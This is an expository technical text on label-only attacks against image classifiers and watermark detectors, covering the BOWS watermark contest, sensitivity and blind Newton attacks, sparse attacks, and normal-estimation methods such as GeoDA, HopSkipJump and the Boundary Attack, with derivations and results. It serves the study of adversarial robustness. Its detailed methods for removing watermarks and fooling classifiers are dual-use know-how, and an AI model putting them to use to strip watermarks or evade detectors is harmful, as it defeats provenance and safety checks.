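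A designer can make the measurements less informative without adding noise. El Choubassi and Moulin's detector weighs its inputs by a formula with an adjustable exponent, and the value 0.6 suits their model of images best. Raising it to 0.8 reduced by about 6% the rate at which detection errors fall off with signal length, but it cut the information in each of the attacker's measurements nearly eightfold. The attacker then needs about eight times as many measurements, though the number is still proportional to $N$.

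### Curved boundaries

*The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) dropped the requirement that the attacker know anything about how the detector works. The attack uses only the detector's yes-or-no output, and the paper proposes it for removing and forging watermarks. *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) gives the steps in detail.

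The attacker starts with the marked image $y$ and a random direction $t$, and uses bisection to find the multiple $\beta$ for which $y + \beta t$ lies on the boundary. The goal is to reduce the squared length of $\beta t$. The attacker changes one component of $t$ by 0.001, bisects again, and records how much the squared length changed. Repeating this for every component gives the gradient. The attacker then moves $t$ against the gradient, trying a large step first and making each new try 30% smaller until the length goes down. If the result isn't good enough, the attacker repeats the process from the new direction.

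This measures how the distance to the boundary depends on the direction, and the normal comes out indirectly. On a flat boundary with normal $w$, working out the derivative gives

$$2\beta^2\left(t - \frac{\lVert t\rVert^2}{w\cdot t}\,w\right),$$

which is zero exactly when $t$ points along $w$. One step of the right length, $1/(2\beta^2)$, turns a random $t$ onto the normal. When the boundary curves, further rounds correct the direction from wherever the last one ended, so the attack doesn't depend on one map being valid everywhere.

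Despite its name, the version that Comesaña and Pérez-González ran was ordinary gradient descent. Newton's method uses second derivatives to choose the step, but they replaced the matrix of second derivatives with the identity matrix to reduce computation.

### The BOWS contest

The European research network ECRYPT tested these methods in a contest called Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), which ran from December 2005 to June 2006. The organisers posted three marked greyscale pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and a web page that reported whether an uploaded picture still carried the mark. Contestants had to remove the mark from all three while keeping the quality above a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 30 decibels (dB). PSNR expresses L2 distance on a logarithmic scale. A root-mean-square change of 8 levels per pixel gives about 30 dB, and each further 20 dB means a change ten times smaller.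 The watermarking method was secret until 15 March 2006 and public after that.

Westfeld reports that the organisers initially limited queries to 40 a day from each internet address, raised the limit to 5,000 in January, and cut it to 3,000 by the end of March.

Craver, Atakli and Yu won the secret phase with hardly any sensitivity measurement. As they describe in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (2007), they damaged pictures beyond recognition in selected ways and checked which damage the watermark survived. This showed that the mark sat in certain coefficients of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each block of 8 by 8 pixels as 64 frequencies. Because they knew what watermark designers usually do, they needed dozens of queries rather than thousands. They found that amplifying a few coefficients made the detector fail, and finished with an average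 of 39.22 dB.

Westfeld's first sensitivity attack failed. For 308 of the 4,096 coefficients he tested, both raising and lowering the coefficient removed the watermark. This can't happen with a flat boundary, because if a change in one direction crosses it, the opposite change moves away from it. He suspected that the decoder inside the detector was making the boundary irregular at the scale of his changes.

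He got better results by starting with very large changes to very few coefficients. In a picture of a strawberry, changing three was enough. He then tried adding other coefficients one by one. Before each query, he computed on his own machine how large the combined change could be without lowering the quality below his best result so far, so a yes always meant an improvement. About 2,500 queries raised the strawberry picture from 42.6 to 49.0 dB. After about 100,000 queries per picture, he had reached 57 to 61 dB with no pixel changed by more than 4 levels. The watermark used 12 of the 64 frequencies, or 49,152 coefficients per picture, so he made about two queries per coefficient. This is good support for the linear count, if $N$ is the number of values the detector actually uses.

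| Attack | What the attacker knew | Detector calls | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craver and colleagues | Method secret, partly deduced | Dozens to deduce the method | 39.2 dB on average |
| Earl | Method secret | Slightly over 1,500 | About 38, 35 and 36 dB |
| Westfeld | Method public | About 100,000 per picture | 60.7, 57.1 and 57.3 dB |
| Blind Newton attack, one round | Nothing about the method used | One bisection for each of 262,144 pixels | 56.3, 57.0 and 58.2 dB |

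Comesaña and Pérez-González report Earl's figures as well as their own. To get theirs, they first guessed the secret key by trying numbers in order, which took nine days on one computer, and then ran the blind attack against their own copy of the detector. Through the contest's web page, one round would have taken more than 500 days at the most generous limit, since it needs 2.6 million queries even at ten per bisection. The result therefore shows that yes-or-no answers contain enough information for the attack, but not that an outsider could have collected them from that server.

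Even with only 4,096 of the 262,144 gradient components measured and the rest set to zero, quality was above 40 dB for all three pictures. The perturbation was also mostly in the 12 frequencies that the detector reads, although the attack did not search for them. When Comesaña and Pérez-González erased everything outside those frequencies, quality rose by only about 1 to 2 dB.

The perturbations were fragile, though. When a reviewer copied the attacked pictures out of the article's PDF and ran the detector on them, it found the watermark again. Comesaña and Pérez-González reproduced this for two of the three pictures, and after a noise-reducing filter was applied, the detector found the watermark in all three. Their explanation is that smoothing removes more of the perturbation than of the watermark. Any attack that stops just across the boundary, including one on a classifier, runs a similar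 risk if the image is processed before the model receives it.

Piva and Barni, who organised the first BOWS contest, concluded in *Design and analysis of the first BOWS Contest* (2007) that the sensitivity attack had been the most successful. For the second contest, the designers built countermeasures into the watermark, and in one stage the organisers lifted the limit of 30 calls a day to allow sensitivity attacks. In *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009), Westfeld describes how he got round the countermeasures.

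### Detectors and classifiers

For about twenty years, people attacking watermarks and people attacking classifiers took little notice of each other. Quiring and colleagues argue that they were working on the same problem. A watermark detector is a two-class classifier with the labels "mark" and "no mark". Removing a watermark with as little change as possible is therefore the same minimisation problem as finding an adversarial example, with the marked picture as the original image and "no mark" as the wanted label. An attack that uses only inputs and answers works the same way on a detector as on a classifier. The argument also holds for classifiers with many classes, because the attacker still has only one region to enter.

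Classification and watermarking differ in several ways. A classifier's boundary has to fit its training data, while a watermark designer can choose the detector's boundary fairly freely. Knowing a watermark is enough to defeat it, but an attacker who knows everything about a classifier still has work to do. Poisoning the training data has no counterpart in watermarking, and averaging many pictures that carry the same mark has none in classification.

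The argument is hard to fault as a description of the problem the attacker has to solve, but it does not show how hard that problem is. Quiring and colleagues used the blind Newton attack to remove a simple correlation watermark from all 50 pictures they tested, but they did not run it on a classifier. The attack they did carry over went in the other direction, from machine learning to watermarking. They trained a neural network to imitate a watermark detector, computed perturbations on the network, and removed the mark from all 250 test pictures.

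Watermark detectors are in one respect easier to attack than neural networks. A correlation detector's decision boundary has the same normal everywhere, so a sensitivity map made on one picture works on every other picture with the same watermark. The normal to a neural network's boundary changes from point to point, so the attacker has to make a new map for each original image, and perhaps several during one attack.

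The published measurements suggest a similar geometry, with the boundary far away in most directions and very close in a few. Westfeld needed random noise at 17 to 20 dB to destroy the BOWS watermarks, while his final perturbations were at 57 to 61 dB, so the noise was about a hundred times as large as the directed change. For ResNet-50, the ratio between the distances given earlier for random noise and for HopSkipJumpAttack was nearly 60.

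### What the map shows about "which pixels matter"

The weights show which small changes would flip the label at this boundary point. They don't show how much each pixel contributes to the score. A black pixel with a weight of 2 currently contributes nothing, but the score may be more sensitive to it than to any other pixel in the image.

The map also differs from a saliency map, which shows how strongly the score of the predicted class responds to each pixel at the original image. At a boundary between two classes, the normal points along the gradient of the difference between their scores. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the "tiger cat" and "lynx" scores at a rate of 3 each. The pixel stands out on a saliency map for "tiger cat" but has no weight in the normal. If brightening another pixel raises "tiger cat" at a rate of 1 and lowers "lynx" at the same rate, its saliency is 1 but its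 weight is 2.

The two maps are also computed at different images. If the attacker reached the boundary by blending a cat with a Dalmatian, the weights describe the classifier's sensitivity at that blended image. A different starting image would have led to another boundary point and probably another map. The saliency map and the normal agree everywhere only for a linear classifier with two classes, where the two scores are opposites.

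*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2022) proposes using normals to the decision boundary to explain a classification. It argues that an explanation should refer to the boundaries near the image, and builds one from the gradients at nearby boundary points. When the boundary is smooth, the gradient at the image points close to the normal, and networks trained to resist adversarial examples tend to have smoother boundaries. The paper gives this as the reason why saliency maps of such networks look more sensible to people. Its methods require the model's gradients. A label-only attacker could estimate the same normals, but would first have to find the boundary point nearest the image, and bisection seldom finds that point.

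Any map made by changing one pixel at a time can mislead when pixels matter only together. Its results can differ from point to point, even though each is correct where the attacker measured it. Suppose a classifier returns "bright" when $p_1 \geq 0.5$ or $p_2 \geq 0.5$. At (0.51, 0.51), no change to a single pixel alters the label, so both pixels appear irrelevant, although darkening both by 0.02 flips it. At (0.49, 0.49), brightening either pixel by 0.01 flips the label, so both appear equally important. Between these points, the boundary has a corner at (0.5, 0.5), where no normal exists. An attacker who blends (0.8, 0.8) with (0.4, 0) meets the boundary at (0.5, 0.2), where the map gives all the weight to $p_1$.

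In the BOWS contest, Westfeld tried to find out which frequencies carried the watermark by erasing them one at a time from the whole picture, but the watermark survived every time. He then erased them in pairs, triples and groups of four until he had identified the 12 that mattered. Excluding the average brightness of a block, there are 63 frequencies, which form 1,953 pairs, few enough to test. The 150,528 values of a colour photograph form over 11 billion pairs, which is too many to test.

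His results also show that it makes little sense to speak of *the* pixels that matter. He removed the mark from the strawberry picture by changing three coefficients by about 608 each, and later did the same with the same picture and detector by changing 424 coefficients by about 5 each.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

Some attackers want to alter few pixels and don't mind altering them a lot. If the boundary is flat, they can use the sensitivity map to choose the pixels with the largest product of weight and remaining room to change. In the four-pixel example, changing $p_1$ alone is enough to cross the boundary. But building the map takes one bisection per value, and a sparse attack can work without it.

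Lukas Schott and co-workers introduced the pointwise attack in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018). It starts by turning pixels black or white at random until the classifier gets the label wrong. It then restores the altered pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration if the label is still wrong. The attack ends when restoring any single remaining pixel would make the label correct again. Each trial takes one query, with no bisection.

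Craver and colleagues had used essentially the same procedure against BOWS more than ten years earlier. They damaged the largest coefficients in order until the watermark failed, then restored them one at a time, damaging a coefficient again if the watermark came back. For the first picture, they list successive attacks with seven, six, five and four amplified coefficients, with quality rising from 37.5 to 39.7 dB. The last four changes were large enough to leave obvious blocks in the picture.

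The result depends on the order in which the attack tries to restore pixels. Suppose altering pixel A is enough to change the label, and so is altering B and C together, but neither B nor C is enough alone. An attack that starts with all three altered and tries A first will restore it, because the altered B and C keep the label wrong. It then can't restore either B or C, so it ends with two altered pixels when one would have been enough. Running the attack again in another order, or from different noise, may find the smaller set. For the same reason, the pixels left at the end are only one set that changes the label, and there may be others.

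For large photographs, trying one pixel per query is slow. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and if the starting image alters half of them, a single pass takes about 25,000 queries. Most of the altered pixels are unnecessary, so it makes sense to restore many at once. If exactly 100 fixed pixels were needed, repeatedly halving the groups would find them in about 900 queries. Real classifiers don't have a fixed list of needed pixels, so that figure is only a guide to what grouping can save.

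Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022) present SparseEvo, an attack that tests combinations of pixels, in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*. Each candidate image is represented by a string of zeros and ones that records whether each pixel comes from the original or the starting image. The attack combines and mutates a small population of these strings, and keeps a new candidate if its label is acceptable and it is closer to the original than the worst one in the population. They report that SparseEvo needs far fewer queries than the pointwise attack. Because each query tests a whole combination, the search can also keep pixels that work only together, which a map made one pixel at a time would miss.

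*GeoDA* (Rahmati et al., 2020) also uses the normal to the boundary but does not measure it pixel by pixel. It treats the boundary near the image as flat and estimates the normal from the labels of randomly perturbed images. To make a sparse perturbation, it changes the image along the largest components of the estimate.

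## Estimating the boundary's direction from random probes

Pixel-by-pixel measurement is slow because each query concerns a single value. An attacker can instead change all the values at once, at random, and get a little information about every one of them from each label. They start at a boundary point $b$, draw $B$ random vectors $u_1, \dots, u_B$, and send the images $b + \delta u_i$, where $\delta$ is a small number that sets the size of the changes. Each of these queries is a probe. The attacker records $\phi_i = +1$ if probe $i$ passes and $\phi_i = -1$ if it fails, and computes

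$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \phi_i\, u_i .$$

A failed probe enters the average with its direction reversed, since the opposite change would probably have passed.

The two-pixel classifier used earlier returns "light" when $3x_1 + x_2 \geq 400$. Suppose the attacker wants "light" and makes four probes around the boundary point (110, 70).

| Change to the two values | Change in $3x_1 + x_2$ | Label | Change with its sign |
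|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | +7 | light | (2, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | dark | (1, −1) |
| (0, −2) | −2 | dark | (0, 2) |
| (−2, 1) | −5 | dark | (2, −1) |

The average of the last column is (1.25, 0.25), a ratio of 5:1. The true normal has a ratio of 3:1, so the direction estimated from four labels is off by about 7 degrees.

### Why the average points along the normal

Assume that the boundary is flat near $b$, that $w$ is the normal scaled to length 1, and that each component of a probe is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. Split each probe into a part along the normal and a part $r_i$ parallel to the boundary:

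$$u_i = z_i\, w + r_i .$$

Moving parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, so the label depends only on the sign of $z_i$. Multiplying by that sign gives

$$\phi_i u_i = |z_i|\, w + \phi_i r_i .$$

The first term always points along the normal towards the passing side, and $|z_i|$ averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. The second term averages zero, because $r_i$ is independent of $z_i$ and is as likely to point one way along the boundary as the other. The expected value of $\hat{w}$ is therefore $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,w$. In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive the same result from the known formula for the mean of a Gaussian distribution cut off by a plane.

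### How accurate the estimate is

With a limited number of probes, the sideways parts don't cancel completely. Write $d$ for the number of dimensions in which the probes vary, which is $N$ when they cover the whole image. Each sideways component of the average has variance $1/B$, and there are $d-1$ of them, so the squared length of the sideways error is about $d/B$. The part along the normal has length $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. By Pythagoras, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the normal is about

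$$\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2/\pi + d/B}} .$$

For a photograph with $d = 150{,}528$, this gives the following figures.

| Probes | Expected cosine | Angle to the normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 88.8° |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 86.3° |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 78.4° |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 57° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 26° |

As long as there are far fewer probes than dimensions, doubling the cosine takes four times as many probes.

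Random probes overlap slightly unless the attacker makes them perpendicular to one another. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) bounded the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions for perpendicular probes. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave an exact formula, which is about $\sqrt{2B/(\pi d)}$ for $B$ probes and large images with $d$ dimensions. With 10,000 probes, the expected cosine is 0.206, compared with 0.201 for ordinary random probes. The difference becomes substantial only when there are about as many probes as dimensions, where the expected cosine is 0.80 for perpendicular probes and 0.62 for ordinary ones.

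### Why so poor an estimate is still useful

The estimate from 100 probes is almost parallel to the boundary. If the sensitivities are spread roughly like Gaussian random numbers, the estimate has the right sign for only about 50.7% of the pixel values. But its cosine with the normal is eight times that of a typical random direction. On a flat boundary, it also always points to the passing side, because every $|z_i|$ is positive.

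Suppose the boundary is flat and 1 away from the original image, and the attacker has a boundary point 40 away from the original. They make 100 probes and take a step of length 33 in the estimated direction. The distance from the original along the boundary's normal grows from 1 to 1.68. The sideways distance grows from 40 to about 52, since the step is nearly perpendicular to the existing displacement. The attacker then moves straight back towards the original until they reach the boundary, which divides both distances by 1.68 and leaves the new boundary point about 31 from the original. The best possible step in a typical single random direction, even one pointing to the passing side, would have reduced the distance only to 39.8.

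The same calculation also shows that a flat boundary doesn't reward large batches. Let $S$ be the sideways distance before a round and $S'$ the distance after it, both as multiples of the shortest distance to the boundary. If the attacker always takes the best step, then on average

$$\frac{1}{S'^2} = \frac{1}{S^2} + \frac{2B}{\pi d} .$$

For a given total number of probes, the final distance is about the same however the probes are divided among estimates. In the example, it falls from 40 to about 4.9 whether 10,000 probes go into one estimate or a hundred successive ones. The errors of separate batches are unrelated, so they partly cancel over the course of the attack, as they would within one large average.

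Small batches work better on a real network. The single large batch would require a step of about 336, and no network's boundary stays flat over that distance. For comparison, two images of this size can be at most 388 apart. The small batches need steps of at most 33, and each new estimate is made at the attacker's current position on the boundary. They use extra queries, because every round needs its own bisection.

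### The HopSkipJump estimator and its errors

Bisection leaves the attacker slightly inside the passing region, not exactly on the boundary as assumed so far, so more than half of the probes pass. If every probe passes, the average contains no information about the normal.

Chen and colleagues correct for the imbalance in HopSkipJumpAttack. They subtract the average label $\bar{\phi}$, which they call a baseline, from every label:

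$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{i=1}^{B} (\phi_i - \bar{\phi})\, u_i .$$

Suppose 84 of 100 probes pass, so that $\bar{\phi} = 0.68$. Without the baseline, the sum includes 0.68 times the total of all the random vectors, which is noise. Subtracting the baseline gives the 84 passing probes a weight of 0.32 each and the 16 failing ones a weight of −1.68, so the rarer and more informative answers count for more. Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline reduces the variance once the average label exceeds a threshold on the order of $1/\sqrt{B}$.

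An offset's effect depends on how far the probes move the image across the boundary. HopSkipJump draws probes of equal length. This makes almost no difference in so many dimensions, so $\delta$ now denotes the L2 length of a probe. Each probe moves the image nearly parallel to the boundary, and typically only $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ across it. The table applies the flat-boundary calculation to 100 probes in 150,528 dimensions.

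| Offset, in typical movements across the boundary | Probes that pass | Cosine without baseline | Cosine with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Larger probes make the offset less important, but they increase the error from the boundary's curvature. If the boundary bends like a sphere of radius $R$, it is about $\delta^2/2R$ away from its tangent plane at a distance $\delta$ from the boundary point. For $R = 10$, this equals the distance a typical probe moves perpendicular to the boundary when $\delta$ is 0.05. In many dimensions, the curvature along a random probe is close to the average over all directions, so a boundary that curves sharply in a few directions and is flat in the rest causes little error. Rahmati and colleagues base their method on evidence that the mean curvature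 near natural images is low. Curvature also produces wrong labels mainly for probes that run nearly parallel to the boundary, which contribute little to the estimate.

Chen and colleagues set $\delta = D/d$, where $D$ is the current image's distance from the original. They derive this from a lower bound on the cosine between the normal and the average of infinitely many probes,

$$1 - \frac{9\,\delta^2 d^2}{8R^2},$$

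where $R$ is now the length of the gradient divided by the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. With their choice of $\delta$, the bound becomes $1 - 9D^2/8R^2$, and the number of dimensions drops out. It is a worst-case guarantee, and it has no force until $D$ is smaller than $R$. The stopping rule for bisection fits this probe size, because the leftover offset is then at most one typical movement across the boundary, the third row of the table.

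They tested the proposed probe size on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Of five sizes, from a hundredth of the proposed size to a hundred times it, the proposed size gave the highest average cosine between the estimate and the network's true gradient. The baseline helped most when the size was badly chosen. The formula given for this test has an extra factor of 10, so the best probes were apparently ten times as long as the main formula gives.

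Rounding to 8-bit values erases such small probes. At $D = 40$, the formula changes a typical pixel value by 0.0002 of a level. Li and colleagues ran into rounding errors when they attacked commercial face-recognition services. They rounded every probe before sending it and used the change that remained, instead of the intended one, in the average. This removes the mismatch, but the probes must still be large enough for some change to remain after rounding. Changing every value by one level gives a probe of length 1.52, while HopSkipJump's median perturbation is 0.84, so near the end of an attack such probes are longer than the distance to the original image.

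Rahmati and colleagues chose the probe size by trial. They sent 1,000 probes of various sizes around one boundary point and counted the labels. None of the probes got the original label when they were too small, because the point was not exactly on the boundary, or when they were too large, because the added noise was enough to fool the network by itself. The useful sizes are in between, where about half the probes get the original label.

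### Probing fewer dimensions

The sideways error depends on $d/B$, so an attacker who can't afford more probes can reduce $d$ instead. They draw the probes from a subspace, a restricted set of directions such as patterns that vary smoothly across the image. Let $\rho$ be the length of the normal's projection onto the subspace, as a fraction of its full length. The estimate can recover only this part, so the expected cosine becomes

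$$\rho \cdot \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2/\pi + d/B}},$$

with $d$ now the dimension of the subspace. A grid of 14 by 14 cells with three colours has 588 dimensions, each cell covering 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph. With 100 probes, the cosine is about $0.31\rho$, so a subspace containing half of the normal's length gives 0.16, compared with 0.02 for the whole image.

The subspace has to be well chosen. The normal's projection onto a subspace spanned by 588 random directions has only about a sixteenth of the normal's length, which brings the cosine back to 0.02. Even with a good subspace, no number of probes can raise the cosine above $\rho$. On a flat boundary with $\rho = 0.5$, any adversarial perturbation within the subspace is at least twice as long as the shortest one in the full space.

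Li and colleagues used this idea in the HopSkipJump framework and tried three subspaces. For the first, they drew random noise on a coarse grid and smoothly enlarged it to the size of the image, because earlier work had observed that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar sensitivities. The second kept the low spatial frequencies, which they expected to hold most of the gradient. For the third, they computed gradients on five networks of their own, averaged them across the networks for each of 280,000 cases, and extracted the most common directions with principal component analysis. Each subspace had 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number.

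The experiments used targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet images. An attack succeeded if the mean squared change per pixel value fell below a threshold. The thresholds of 0.001 and 0.0001 correspond to L2 distances of about 12.3 and 3.9.

| Threshold | Queries | HopSkipJump | Coarse grid | Low frequencies | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
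| 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

The gain over HopSkipJump is large, but the differences among the subspaces are small, given that each pair of images accounts for two percentage points. The learned directions took far more work than the others and did no better. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 cases may be too few to find the best directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

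They also report that the subspace contained a share of 0.5 of the gradient and that this raised the expected cosine to around 0.06. The two figures agree if the share refers to squared length, which makes $\rho$ about 0.71. If it refers to length, as their definition states, the cosine would be 0.04. Both values are a clear improvement on 0.02.

### How GeoDA divides its queries among the rounds

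An attacker with a fixed query budget has to decide how many probes to spend on each estimate. Rahmati and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. In their analysis, each round with a perfect normal would multiply the remaining excess distance by a factor $\lambda$ below 1, which depends on the boundary's curvature. Random error in the estimate adds to the distance, but later rounds shrink this addition as well. After $T$ rounds the total error is proportional to

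$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\lambda^{T-t}\, r_t}{\sqrt{B_t}},$$

where $B_t$ is the number of probes in round $t$ and $r_t$ the distance to the boundary. An error in the first round has shrunk $T-1$ times by the end, while an error in the last round remains in full. If $r_t$ changes little from one round to the next, the sum is smallest when each round gets $\lambda^{-2/3}$ times as many probes as the one before. The condition is least accurate at the beginning, when the distance falls fastest.

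After trying several values on ten images, they chose $\lambda = 0.6$, so each round uses about 41% more probes than the one before. With 70 probes in the first round, a budget of 20,000 lasts for 14 rounds, and the last uses nearly 5,900. In their tests, this schedule did better than rounds of equal size, and using the whole budget in a single round did worst. HopSkipJump also increases its batches, but more slowly, using $100\sqrt{t}$ probes in round $t$, and took 42 rounds to use the same budget.

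Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern on a Swin Transformer, a newer type of image network. Using fewer probes per estimate gave better results early in their attack and worse results later.

Rahmati and colleagues tested GeoDA on a ResNet-50 with 350 ImageNet images. The table shows their median L2 distances for untargeted attacks. The last column shows the results Chen and colleagues had reported for HopSkipJump on a 50-layer ResNet.

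| Queries | HopSkipJump, run by Rahmati and colleagues | GeoDA, whole image | GeoDA, low frequencies | HopSkipJump, run by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.56 | 11.76 | 8.16 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 4.01 | 3.35 | 2.51 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 1.85 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.84 |

Restricting GeoDA to low frequencies reduces the distance by 31% at 1,000 queries but by only 5% at 20,000, as expected from the limit on a fixed subspace. GeoDA's lead over HopSkipJump is less certain, because Chen and colleagues' distances for HopSkipJump are smaller than those for whole-image GeoDA at every budget. However, they used 100 images from ten classes, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

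In a later independent test, Ma and colleagues ran both attacks on the same 1,000 images and also found that GeoDA did better with few queries. Against a vision transformer, GeoDA's mean distance after 2,000 queries was 12.9, compared with 19.4 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump had the smaller mean distance, at 5.6 compared with 6.3 for GeoDA.

### Adaptive subspaces and borrowed directions

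Later attacks tried to choose the subspace better. According to a comparison of attacks in *Back in Black* (2021), NonLinear-BA replaces the fixed set of directions with a neural network that turns a short random vector into an image-sized probe. PSBA, according to *BlackboxBench* (2023), searches for the best scale of the subspace during the attack. With 100 probes, reducing the subspace from 9,408 dimensions to 588 raises the cosine unless the normal's share in the subspace falls by a factor of more than 3.8, and an attacker can't know that share in advance.

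Some attacks estimate only the signs of the gradient's components. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the best of many random vectors of +1s and −1s matches those signs. They conclude that enough random draws will find a good match, but that the search is inefficient in high dimensions. Their own attack estimates the signs in structured groups instead.

For each estimate, Ma and colleagues compute the gradient on one or more surrogate networks and add it to the random probes. Their attack measures how the distance to the boundary changes with direction, but it combines signs and random vectors in the same way. If the surrogate's direction got the same weight as a random probe, even a perfect one among 100 probes would give a cosine of only 0.1. They therefore use extra queries for bisection to measure how much the surrogate's direction and the combined random direction each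 contribute, and weight them accordingly. Then a surrogate whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the true gradient brings the whole estimate to about 0.3, and the 100 random probes add almost nothing.

The benefit depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Against a ResNet-101, adding a ResNet-50 as surrogate cut the mean distance after 2,000 queries from 21.2 to 7.1. Against the vision transformer, the same surrogate helped a little at first, but after 10,000 queries the distance was 5.2, compared with 4.6 without any surrogate. Adding ConViT, a network closer in design to the target, reduced it to 3.6. In targeted attacks on the same transformer, even with both surrogates, the distance from the original after 20,000 queries was 12.7, compared with 8.3 for random probes alone.

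## Moving along the boundary towards the original image

A boundary point found by bisection can be dozens of times as far from the original image as the nearest boundary point is. The attacks in this section start from such a point and move it closer over many rounds, always keeping an image with an acceptable label. They differ mainly in how they choose the direction of each move and in what they assume about the boundary's curvature.

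### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack to work without any estimate of the normal. It takes random steps and rejects those that lose the label. If $D$ is the current image's L2 distance from the original, one step works as follows:

1. The attacker adds a random change of length $\delta D$, then moves the result back onto the sphere of radius $D$ around the original. This sideways step alters the image but leaves its distance unchanged.
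2. The attacker moves the image straight towards the original by $\varepsilon D$.
3. If the new image has an acceptable label, it replaces the current one. Otherwise the attacker keeps the current image and draws another random change.

The attack adjusts $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ as it runs. Where the boundary is flat, a small sideways step from a boundary point keeps the label about half the time, so the attacker also queries some images right after the sideways step. If far fewer than half keep the label, the boundary bends noticeably within the length of the step, and the attacker reduces $\delta$. If half or more keep it, the attacker increases $\delta$. The attacker tunes $\varepsilon$ by the success rate of the complete step, with a threshold of, for example, 25%. The attack has converged once $\varepsilon$ is practically zero.

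Progress is fast at first and then very slow. Let $h$ be the distance from the original to a flat boundary. In a typical random direction, the best sideways step and the longest inward step it allows shorten $D$ by a fraction of about

$$\frac{(D/h)^2 - 1}{2N}.$$

For 150,528 values this is 0.5% when $D = 40h$, but only one part in 300,000 when $D = 1.4h$. Brendel and colleagues' illustrated run slowed in the same way. The root-mean-square change per pixel value fell from 95 levels to 12 after 1,229 queries, 1.7 after 8,272 and 0.28 after 200,667.

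The main test used 250 ImageNet images and three networks. The score is the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, reported here in units of $10^{-7}$.

| Attack | Uses gradients | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | yes | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | yes | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini and Wagner | yes | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
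| Boundary Attack | no | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack's typical perturbation was shorter than Carlini and Wagner's on all three networks, but longer than DeepFool's. On ResNet-50, it was about two-thirds as long as Carlini and Wagner's. The Carlini and Wagner attack ran with its default settings, so the comparison doesn't show the best result gradient-based attacks can achieve. The perturbations are too small to store in an 8-bit file, since a score of $10^{-7}$ is a root-mean-square change of 0.08 of an intensity level.

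In targeted attacks on VGG-19, the Boundary Attack scored 99 and the Carlini and Wagner attack scored 57, so the Boundary Attack's perturbation was about a third longer. It was nearly six times as long as in the untargeted test. In the targeted run with the tiger cat and the Dalmatian, people could clearly recognise the cat after about 10,000 queries.

The result also depends on chance. Ten runs of the attack on one image ended at two local minima, with perturbations about 1.5 times as long at one as at the other.

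### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards its rejected steps, although a rejection carries as much information about the boundary as a success. HopSkipJump uses both kinds of answer to estimate the normal. In round $t$, the attacker

1. bisects between the current image and the original to reach a boundary point $b$ at distance $D$ from the original;
2. estimates the normal at $b$ from random probes, as the previous section explained;
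3. moves from $b$ along the estimate $\hat{w}$ by a length $\xi = D/\sqrt{t}$, halving $\xi$ until the label is acceptable.

The next round begins with another bisection towards the original. The new boundary point is therefore

$$b_{t+1} = \alpha\, x_0 + (1-\alpha)\left(b_t + \xi_t \hat{w}_t\right),$$

where $\hat{w}_t$ has length 1 and bisection determines $\alpha$.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the nearest boundary point is 31.6 levels from the original, and the first bisection stopped at a point 58.9 away. Using the exact normal, the attacker steps from there to (150, 136), well inside the "light" region, and bisects back to a boundary point 36.1 from the original. The next two rounds reduce the distance to 33.1 and then 32.2.

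Chen and colleagues prove a convergence result for this loop, but under generous conditions. The attacker knows the exact normal, the classifier has two classes, and its score is smooth, with a slope that never vanishes on the boundary. Let $r_t$ be the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the normal. With steps of length $D/t^{q}$, where $q$ lies between 1/4 and 1/2,

$$1 - r_t \leq \frac{c}{t^{1/2-q}}$$

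for some constant $c$. The perturbation therefore becomes perpendicular to the boundary. This is true at the nearest boundary point, but it can also be true elsewhere, so the attack may still settle in the wrong place. The guaranteed rate is slow too. Even with $q$ close to 1/4, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. HopSkipJump itself uses $q = 1/2$, where the bound no longer shrinks at all. The choice rests on experiment: on CIFAR-10 it did better than constant steps and than steps that shrank faster or not at all.

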